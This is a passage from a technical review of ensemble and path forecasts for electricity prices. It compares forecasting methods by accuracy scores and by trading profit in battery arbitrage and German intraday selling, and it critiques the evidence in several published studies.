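As with a single sale, mean prices are enough for an operator who fixes the whole schedule in advance and cares only about average profit. *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage* (Lipiecki and Weron, 2026) studies a similar problem, in which a battery operator can buy 1 megawatt-hour in one hour of the day-ahead auction and sell it in a later hour, at an operating cost of 25 euros per cycle. In the main strategy, the operator places both orders without price limits whenever the point forecasts imply a profit.

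One study compared foundation models, which are pretrained on large datasets and can be used without further training, with models built for electricity prices. From 2021 to 2025, the best strategy used no price paths and earned 92.5% of the perfect-foresight profit in Germany, 86.4% in Poland and 83.3% in Spain.

Better forecasts added little profit. In Germany, the foundation model TabPFN-3 had a forecast error (CRPS) 14.5% lower than a specialised neural network's, but the battery earned only 1.1% more with it. With Moirai-2, another foundation model, the error was 77% higher than with TabPFN-3 and the battery earned 7.7% less. The battery's schedule depends mainly on which hours are forecast to be cheap and which expensive, so an error that shifts the whole day's prices by the same amount hardly changes it.

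Lipiecki and Weron also set price limits using marginal quantiles. They linked the two orders, so the market accepted either both or neither. The limits prevented some losses but also some profitable trades. The best German total fell from 132,716 euros without limits to 125,903 with the loosest limits and 86,123 with the tightest.

Calculating the expected profit from such limits requires the joint distribution of the buying and selling prices, not just a marginal forecast of each. With the tightest limits, the buying order accepts prices up to the 75th percentile and the selling order accepts prices from the 25th percentile up. The chance that both prices are acceptable is 50% if the two prices always move together and 75% if they always move in opposite directions.

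### Replanning with one forecast

Many operators optimise the battery's schedule for a single forecast, carry out the first action, and repeat when new information arrives. This *rolling re-optimisation* is fast and uses only information available at the time. But each plan assumes the forecast will come true, so it ignores the value of being able to react later.

In the following example, the battery again holds one unit. Today's price is 55 euros, and the price on each of the next two days will be 30 or 70, with equal probability. The table shows expected revenue.

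| Prices on the next two days | Rolling plan on mean prices | Multistage program | Each path optimised separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always match | 55 | 55 | 62.5 |
| Independent | 55 | 60 | 66.25 |
| Always opposite | 55 | 70 | 70 |

Under the rolling plan, the operator compares today's price of 55 with the average price of 50 for each of the next two days and sells today. If the prices are independent, waiting is better. The operator sells tomorrow if the price is 70 and otherwise waits another day for an expected 50, which gives an average of 60.

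The mean plan can lose 5 or 15 euros in this example, even though the problem is linear. The example therefore also qualifies a claim by Pavirani and colleagues that planning on the mean becomes nearly optimal with many paths because the battery problem is linear. Their experiment used six branches and a six-step horizon, which may have been too small to show the value of waiting.

On the intraday market, a full stochastic program must handle thousands of order-book changes and many delivery hours. Hirsch and colleagues consider this computationally intractable and instead add forecasts to a rolling method. Without forecasts, the basic method repeatedly finds the most profitable schedule using only the orders currently on the market. It locks in gains immediately but never waits for a better price.

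Their version also gives the program imaginary orders at forecast prices. Each hour, a regression predicts the distribution of prices over the rest of the trading session. If the 95th percentile of that distribution is 70 euros, the price should be above 70 for about 5% of the remaining time. The program can then plan to sell at 70 and place a real limit order at that price.

In one example, the basic method buys energy at 27 euros and sells it for a later hour at 63. It then gains another euro by switching to a different hour, for a total profit of 37. The forecast version also buys at 27 but waits and sells at 66, earning 39. Waiting is risky because it would have earned only 23 if the selling price had dropped to 50.

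In tests on German order books from February 2023 to December 2024, the forecasts raised profits by 1% to 27% for batteries that take two hours to discharge, and by 13% to 42% for four-hour batteries. The gains were larger for batteries with more capacity. One-hour batteries earned less with the forecasts than without them, probably because one bad prediction affects a larger share of their trades. The backtest assumes that other traders don't react to the battery's orders. It also doesn't include a full stochastic program, so it can't show how much profit is lost by using the simpler method.

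### Testing whether more paths change the decision

The first action matters most because the operator will replan later. To test whether it depends on the sample, the forecaster can draw 20 new ensembles of the same size from the same forecast and solve the problem for each. If 12 recommend selling now and eight recommend waiting, the choice depends on which paths happened to be drawn. The forecaster can then increase the number of paths until the recommendations agree, or check whether the two actions have almost the same value.

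To compare storage strategies, the forecaster needs a large set of new paths, because the profit on the paths used for optimisation is usually higher than the true expected profit. Suppose prices at two selling times are independent, each with a mean of 50 euros and a standard deviation of 20. Choosing the time with the higher average in a sample of ten paths gives an apparent revenue of 53.6 euros on average. With 1,000 paths, it is 50.4. The true expected revenue is 50 in both cases.

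More paths can also help by making the mean more accurate. In the experiment by Pavirani and colleagues, profit from the mean forecast rose by 29% between 10 and 100 paths, but by only 1.4% between 100 and 300. The benchmark for a stochastic program should therefore be a plan based on the mean of a large ensemble.

Finally, the forecaster can remove the dependence between steps by shuffling each step's prices across the paths, then rebuild the tree and solve again. If the first action stays the same on nearly all days, the operator probably doesn't need a more elaborate model of dependence to choose that action. If it often changes, the operator can backtest on real prices to see whether the original paths lead to better trades than the shuffled ones.

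## How the methods compare in accuracy and trading profit

Four studies of the German intraday market, all wholly or partly from Wrocław University of Science and Technology, have compared path ensembles by both accuracy and trading profit. Resampling past forecast errors was about as accurate as the newer methods. Sellers' profits depended more on how they used an ensemble than on how the forecaster built it.

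### Resampling, LQC and the generative network

Chen and colleagues compared the LASSO bootstrap, LQC and two versions of their generative network on hourly products over 200 days, from 13 March to 29 September 2019. The table shows average scores for the peak hours (8:00 to 19:00) and for the other twelve hours. Lower scores are better.

| Score | LASSO bootstrap | LQC | Network, energy score loss | Network, custom loss |
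|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score, peak | 10.18 | 10.86 | 10.30 | 10.37 |
| Energy score, off-peak | 8.04 | 8.86 | 8.20 | 8.20 |
| Dawid-Sebastiani, peak | 38.43 | 45.10 | 34.76 | 34.41 |
| Dawid-Sebastiani, off-peak | 30.63 | 39.05 | 29.82 | 29.60 |
| Variogram (order 1), peak | 34.06 | 41.23 | 33.46 | 33.53 |
| Variogram (order 1), off-peak | 29.98 | 34.96 | 30.43 | 30.33 |

LQC came last on every measure. The bootstrap had the best energy scores, but they were only 1% to 2% better than the network's. It also had the lowest median error in all ten subperiods and the best CRPS, although the network's CRPS was almost as good close to delivery.

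The network did better than the bootstrap on the Dawid-Sebastiani score, with a lead of 3.67 points in peak hours. If both forecasts were normal distributions, that lead would mean the observed path was, on a geometric average, about six times as probable under the network as under the bootstrap. But a few bad hours can dominate this score, and the bootstrap had by far the worst values of any method when forecast errors were largest.

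Chen and colleagues conclude that the network captures the dependence between steps better than the bootstrap, especially in peak hours. The evidence for peak hours is modest. The network was 2% better on the variogram score of order 1 and tied with the bootstrap on the score of order 0.5. In off-peak hours, the bootstrap was better on both scores, by 1% and about 9%.

### What a 4% gain means

To compare profits, Chen and colleagues had a producer sell 1 megawatt-hour for every delivery hour, at a time chosen three hours before delivery. They measured the result as *realised trading potential*:

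$$\text{RTP} = 100\times\frac{\text{profit}-\text{worst possible profit}}{\text{best possible profit}-\text{worst possible profit}}.$$

The best and worst profits are what the producer would have made by selling every hour at its highest or lowest price, chosen with hindsight. If the price ranged from 40 to 60 euros and the producer got 50.40, the RTP is 52, because 50.40 is 52% of the way from the lowest price to the highest.

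| Selling rule | RTP |
|---|---|
| Majority vote over the network's paths | about 52.3 |
| Majority vote over the bootstrap's paths | 51.8 |
| Always sell in the last subperiod | 50.3 |
| Always sell three hours before delivery | 47.5 |

LQC earned less than the simple rule of always selling last. On a scale of 100, the network scored 52.3 and that rule scored 50.3. The paper calls this a 4% improvement, which is correct as a ratio of the two scores, but the producer's revenue did not rise by 4%.

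The points can be roughly converted into euros because Marcjasz and colleagues used the same 200 days and the same fixed sale. They equate about 2,000 euros with about five points, so the whole scale covers roughly 40,000 euros. Two points are then worth about 800 euros on 4,800 megawatt-hours, or about 17 cents per megawatt-hour. At a price of 35 euros per megawatt-hour, that would raise the producer's revenue by about 0.5%.

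Even this small lead is uncertain, because the network's published input list includes prices that would not yet have existed when the forecast was made, as described in the section on scoring-rule networks. If the code used those prices, the lead might disappear without them.

Chen and colleagues also tested rules that sell where a prediction band is highest. Rules using upper bands generally earned more than those using lower bands. With upper bands of 25% to 75% coverage, both versions of the network beat the other methods, and the bootstrap did not beat always selling last.

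The custom loss gave the best results in this range, which the researchers take as a sign that it works as intended. But its extra term rewards a good majority vote, and under majority vote the custom version earned slightly less than the ordinary one. Its advantage with bands may therefore be luck.

### Limit orders in the 2022 and 2023 studies

Serafin and colleagues (2022) reported much larger gains. Their path forecasts beat two established benchmarks by more than 30% on the energy score and led to higher trading profits. Trading on bands approximated from marginal forecasts, without any paths, earned only slightly less.

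*Recent advances in electricity price forecasting* (Weron, 2023) gives the profit as about 1 euro per megawatt-hour but does not name the baseline. If the baseline was a simple rule such as always selling last, the gain would be about 12 points on the RTP scale, or six times the network's gain in the later study.

These figures should be read with caution. Chen and colleagues found LQC much weaker than the 2022 study had, and attribute the change to a mistake in the earlier study's preprocessing code. They do not describe the mistake or give corrected profits. Serafin and Weron co-authored both papers, so the correction comes partly from the original researchers. The trading rules also differed, because the producer in the 2022 study placed limit orders and could react to prices, while the producer in the later test committed to one selling time.

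Marcjasz and colleagues tested the same limit-order strategy with a distributional neural network and a Gaussian copula. Over the 200 days, this combination earned about 2,000 euros more than LQC when the producer sold 1 megawatt-hour every hour, and saved about 1,500 euros when the producer had to buy instead.

The table shows the RTP for their simulated wind producers in Germany's four grid zones.

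| Grid zone | Distributional network with copula | LQC | LASSO bootstrap | Best rule without forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TenneT | 66.9 | 62.3 | 63.8 | 50.2 |
| 50Hertz | 67.3 | 63.3 | 61.6 | 51.4 |
| TransnetBW | 65.4 | 62.2 | 63.8 | 50.1 |
| Amprion | 65.6 | 61.2 | 60.5 | 53.6 |

A high RTP does not guarantee a profit. In the 50Hertz zone, the producer gained about 740 euros with the network, compared with a loss of about 1,280 euros under the best simple rule. In the TransnetBW and Amprion zones, the producer still lost money on these trades with the network, but less than under the simple rules.

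The distributional network performed best in all four zones, but these results are not independent, because the producers traded at the same German prices on the same days. Only their volumes and the direction of their trades differed.

The preprocessing mistake may also affect the 2023 results, because Marcjasz and colleagues describe their LASSO-based methods as identical to those of 2022. Their scores also suggest this. They report a peak energy score of 6.21 for the LASSO bootstrap, 39% below the 10.18 in the later study for the same 200 days. The later study's somewhat longer data windows are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

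The distributional network's score of 8.46 is also lower than any method's in the later study. If the mistake helped only the LASSO methods, the network's lead in profit is more impressive, but if it helped the network too, all the profits may be too high. A rerun on the corrected data would show which is true.

### Quarter-hourly products in 2020

Puć and Janczura tested a different product and year, with 31 five-minute steps per path. Their traders dealt in 1 megawatt-hour for each of the 96 quarter-hours of every day in 2020. The seller made one sale per quarter-hour, and the spread trader made one purchase and one sale. The table shows profits in euros and other results for ensembles that drew on all available past days.

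| Ensemble | Median error | CRPS | Spread trader, fixed median plan | Seller, fixed median plan | Seller, upper band with reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive (past price changes) | 4.982 | 1.947 | 42,144 | 1,125,546 | 1,143,933 |
| Historical simulation | 4.955 | 2.049 | 68,559 | 1,138,255 | 1,188,845 |
| Load, wind and solar scenarios | 4.938 | 2.247 | 66,696 | 1,137,043 | 1,174,691 |

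The naive ensemble had the best CRPS but the lowest profit in every column. Under the fixed plan, the spread trader earned 63% more with historical simulation than with the naive ensemble.

The simple rules serve as a benchmark. Always buying at the first step and selling at the last earned the spread trader 30,953 euros, because prices rose by an average of 0.88 euros during the final hours of trading. Always selling at the last step earned the seller 1,124,427 euros. The naive ensemble's fixed median plan added only about 1,100 euros to the seller's profit, and historical simulation added about 13,800 euros, or 1.2%.

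Puć and Janczura report that their best spread strategy earned about 10% of the profit possible with hindsight, while their best seller strategy reached about 60% of the range from the worst possible result to the best. They conclude that the seller captured much more of what was available, but the spread trader's scale starts at zero profit and the seller's starts at the worst possible result. A seller who picks times at random therefore already gets about 50%.

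The best spread strategy would score about 55 on the seller's scale. The spread trader earned 70,273 euros, almost the same as the 68,100 euros or so that the seller earned above the midpoint between the worst and best possible results.

Fixed plans produced similar gains in the two test years. In 2020, historical simulation gave the seller an RTP of 52.5, compared with 50.5 for always selling last. In 2019, the generative network gave 52.3 for hourly products, compared with 50.3 for always selling last. A seller who commits to a time about three hours before delivery therefore seems to gain about two points from a good ensemble.

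### Reweighting during trading

Updating the plan had a larger effect on the seller's results. With Puć and Janczura's exponential weights, the seller's profit rose by a median of 4% across all strategies and ensembles. Downside risk, which measures how far profits fall below their average, decreased by 0.8%. The simpler inverse-distance weights raised profit by 3.7%.

The benefit came entirely from strategies based on bands. With exponential weights, profits rose by 4% to 6.5% in all ten band strategies and fell slightly in all five median strategies. The fixed band plans had performed poorly before this gain, and only one of the ten beat always selling last, by 42 euros over the whole year.

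For the spread trader, exponential weights raised profit by a median of 2.5% and an average of 15%. The average is inflated by two very weak plans based on the naive ensemble, whose profits rose by 65% and 135%. For one of the better plans, a cautious band rule with historical simulation, profit fell by 12%. The simpler weights reduced profit by a median of 1.2% and increased the risk.

These gains may be overstated because of how the test executes trades. As written, the updating rule uses the average price of a five-minute interval to decide whether to trade, and the trader then receives that same average. But the average is known only after the interval ends, so a seller who reacts to an unusually high average is credited with a price that may no longer be available.

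This bias can't be the whole explanation, because the median strategies used the same prices and gained nothing from updating. A stricter test would execute each trade at the next interval's price. If most of the gain remained, that would be good evidence that reweighting works. Limit orders avoid this problem, because the trader sets the price before the interval begins.

### Why a better score can mean a lower profit

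**The score and the trading rule use different parts of the ensemble.** The CRPS measures how well an ensemble describes the price at each step, including the tails. A trader who plans from the median path only needs to know which steps have the highest and lowest prices. The load, wind and solar scenarios are too similar to one another, which makes their CRPS 15% worse than the naive ensemble's. That similarity does not affect which step has the highest median, so the spread trader still earned 58% more with them than with the naive ensemble.

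The naive ensemble, by contrast, has a realistic spread, but it adds the same past changes to every starting price. Its median path for a given product therefore has nearly the same shape every day, so it is almost no help in judging whether today is a good day to wait.

**A tiny improvement in forecast accuracy can greatly increase trading profit.** Suppose a trader can buy or sell now and must reverse the trade later. The price change is normally distributed with mean zero, and a correct forecast of its conditional mean has a correlation of $r$ with the actual change. Using the forecast multiplies the typical error by $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. A trader who always follows the forecast's direction earns a share $r$ of the profit possible with perfect foresight.

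With $r = 0.1$, the error falls by only 0.5%, but the trader earns 10% of the hindsight profit. Similarly, in 2020 historical simulation's median error was 0.5% lower than the naive ensemble's, and the spread trader earned 9.6% of the hindsight profit with it. The match is partly a coincidence, since the real problem has 31 steps and the naive ensemble also made money. But the example shows why a very small difference in accuracy can matter to a trader.

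**An accurate price level may not help with timing.** In the 2023 study, the LASSO bootstrap's peak energy score was 27% better than the distributional network's, and the bootstrap scored best in five of the eight comparisons. It still earned less in every trading test. The energy score depends on the distance between whole paths, so an error in the price level can outweigh the small differences between steps that determine when to sell. This example is less reliable than the one from 2020 because of the possible data mistake.

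**Profits are also noisier than scores** because a sale depends on the price at one step, while a score uses the prices at all steps. Two methods earn the same amount on days when they choose the same selling time, so their difference in profit comes only from the other days.

A forecaster who knows the trading rule should test the ensemble with that rule as well as with accuracy scores. Choosing an ensemble by profit alone is risky, especially after trying many rules on the same few months of data.

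### How far the results can be trusted

The evidence is thinner than the number of papers suggests, because the studies by Serafin and colleagues, Marcjasz and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues all use the same 200 days of 2019. Agreement between them can confirm a calculation, but it doesn't show that a result holds in another year.

None of the last three trading studies reports a significance test for its differences in profit. The network beat always selling last by an average of 17 cents. If its daily lead had a standard deviation of 2 euros per megawatt-hour, the standard error of that average after 200 independent days would be 14 cents, so the lead could easily be luck. It would take about 550 days for a 17-cent lead to equal two standard errors.

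The backtests also leave out trading costs, which matter most for the spread trader. With historical simulation and a fixed plan, the average profit was 1.95 euros for each megawatt-hour bought and sold, so a bid-ask spread and exchange fees totalling 2 euros would eliminate it. With the naive ensemble, the break-even cost is 1.20 euros. A seller has to make one trade under any rule, so costs affect the comparison between selling rules much less, unless one rule often chooses a time when few people are trading.

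Prices in 2019 and 2020 were also calmer than during the energy crisis. Larger price movements would increase both the possible profit from good timing and the cost of a mistake. Performance could worsen most for methods that depend on a long, stable history.

Maciejowska and Nitka (2026), in *Arbitrage in short-term electricity markets*, study how a small wind and solar producer should split its output between the German day-ahead auction and the intraday market. They build joint ensembles of both prices, electricity demand and renewable output, and test them from July 2019 to June 2023, a period that includes the crisis.

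The *multiple split* method is a form of error resampling. It randomly divides past days into separate groups, fits the forecasting models to one group and collects their errors on another, then repeats this with new divisions. Every variable uses the same division, so the errors keep their correlations across variables.

The intervals' coverage was close to the intended level, and the method did particularly well for the difference between the two market prices. Trading on these forecasts raised average profit and reduced the risk of large losses. These results support resampling in a more turbulent period. But each ensemble member describes the final outcome for one delivery hour, not the price path during trading, so the study does not test when to trade within the last few hours.

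Results from other markets are just as indirect. Weron tests day-ahead trading in Poland, where a trader buys in a cheap hour and sells in an expensive one. The trader earned 37,722 using point forecasts and between 39,848 and 45,396 when setting bid prices from forecast quantiles, depending on the model and the quantiles. In Lipiecki and Weron's more recent German test, however, price limits based on quantiles reduced the battery's profit. The rules differ, since the Polish trader settles rejected bids in the balancing market, while the German battery does not trade when its bids are rejected. Extra information about the distribution therefore raises profit in some market designs but not in others.

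Both trading tests also leave out some of the methods. Chen and colleagues did not include the naive ensemble, which had the best CRPS in the 2020 test, and Puć and Janczura did not include a generative network or a copula. Neither study included Narajewski and Ziel's step-by-step simulation, which beat the naive ensemble on the energy score.

### The methods side by side

The data needs in this table are those of the main studies, not strict minimums.

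| Method | Data needed | Main strength | Common failure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive ensemble of past price changes | About six months of price paths | Realistic spread with no model to fit | Nearly the same expected shape every day | Best CRPS but lowest profits in Puć and Janczura's test |
| Resampled forecast errors | A year or more to fit the forecast, plus about 240 days of errors | Keeps real error patterns across steps | Spread does not adapt to today's conditions; in-sample errors make it too narrow | Best energy score in Chen and colleagues' test; best overall seller profit in 2020 |
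| Step-by-step simulation | A year of five-minute prices, plus market data | Volatility changes along each path | Intervals too wide; errors can build up | Narajewski and Ziel's energy score was 2.9% better than the naive ensemble's over 1,173 days |
| Separate marginals joined by a copula | 636 days for LQC; about 450 for the distributional network | Works with any marginal forecasts | One correlation matrix for all conditions; poor marginals distort it | LQC was weakest in Chen and colleagues' test; the distributional network earned most in Marcjasz and colleagues' test, with doubts about the data |
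| Generative network trained on the energy score | 630 days, pooled over 24 delivery hours | Dependence can change with market data | Ensemble too narrow if the network memorises its training data | Best peak Dawid-Sebastiani score; about two RTP points above always selling last |
| Flows, adversarial networks and diffusion models | Usually thousands of training examples | Flexible distributions and dependence | Missing spikes, too little variety or slow sampling, depending on the model | A flow won on quarter-hourly prices in 2019, but another did poorly on day-ahead prices in 2024 |
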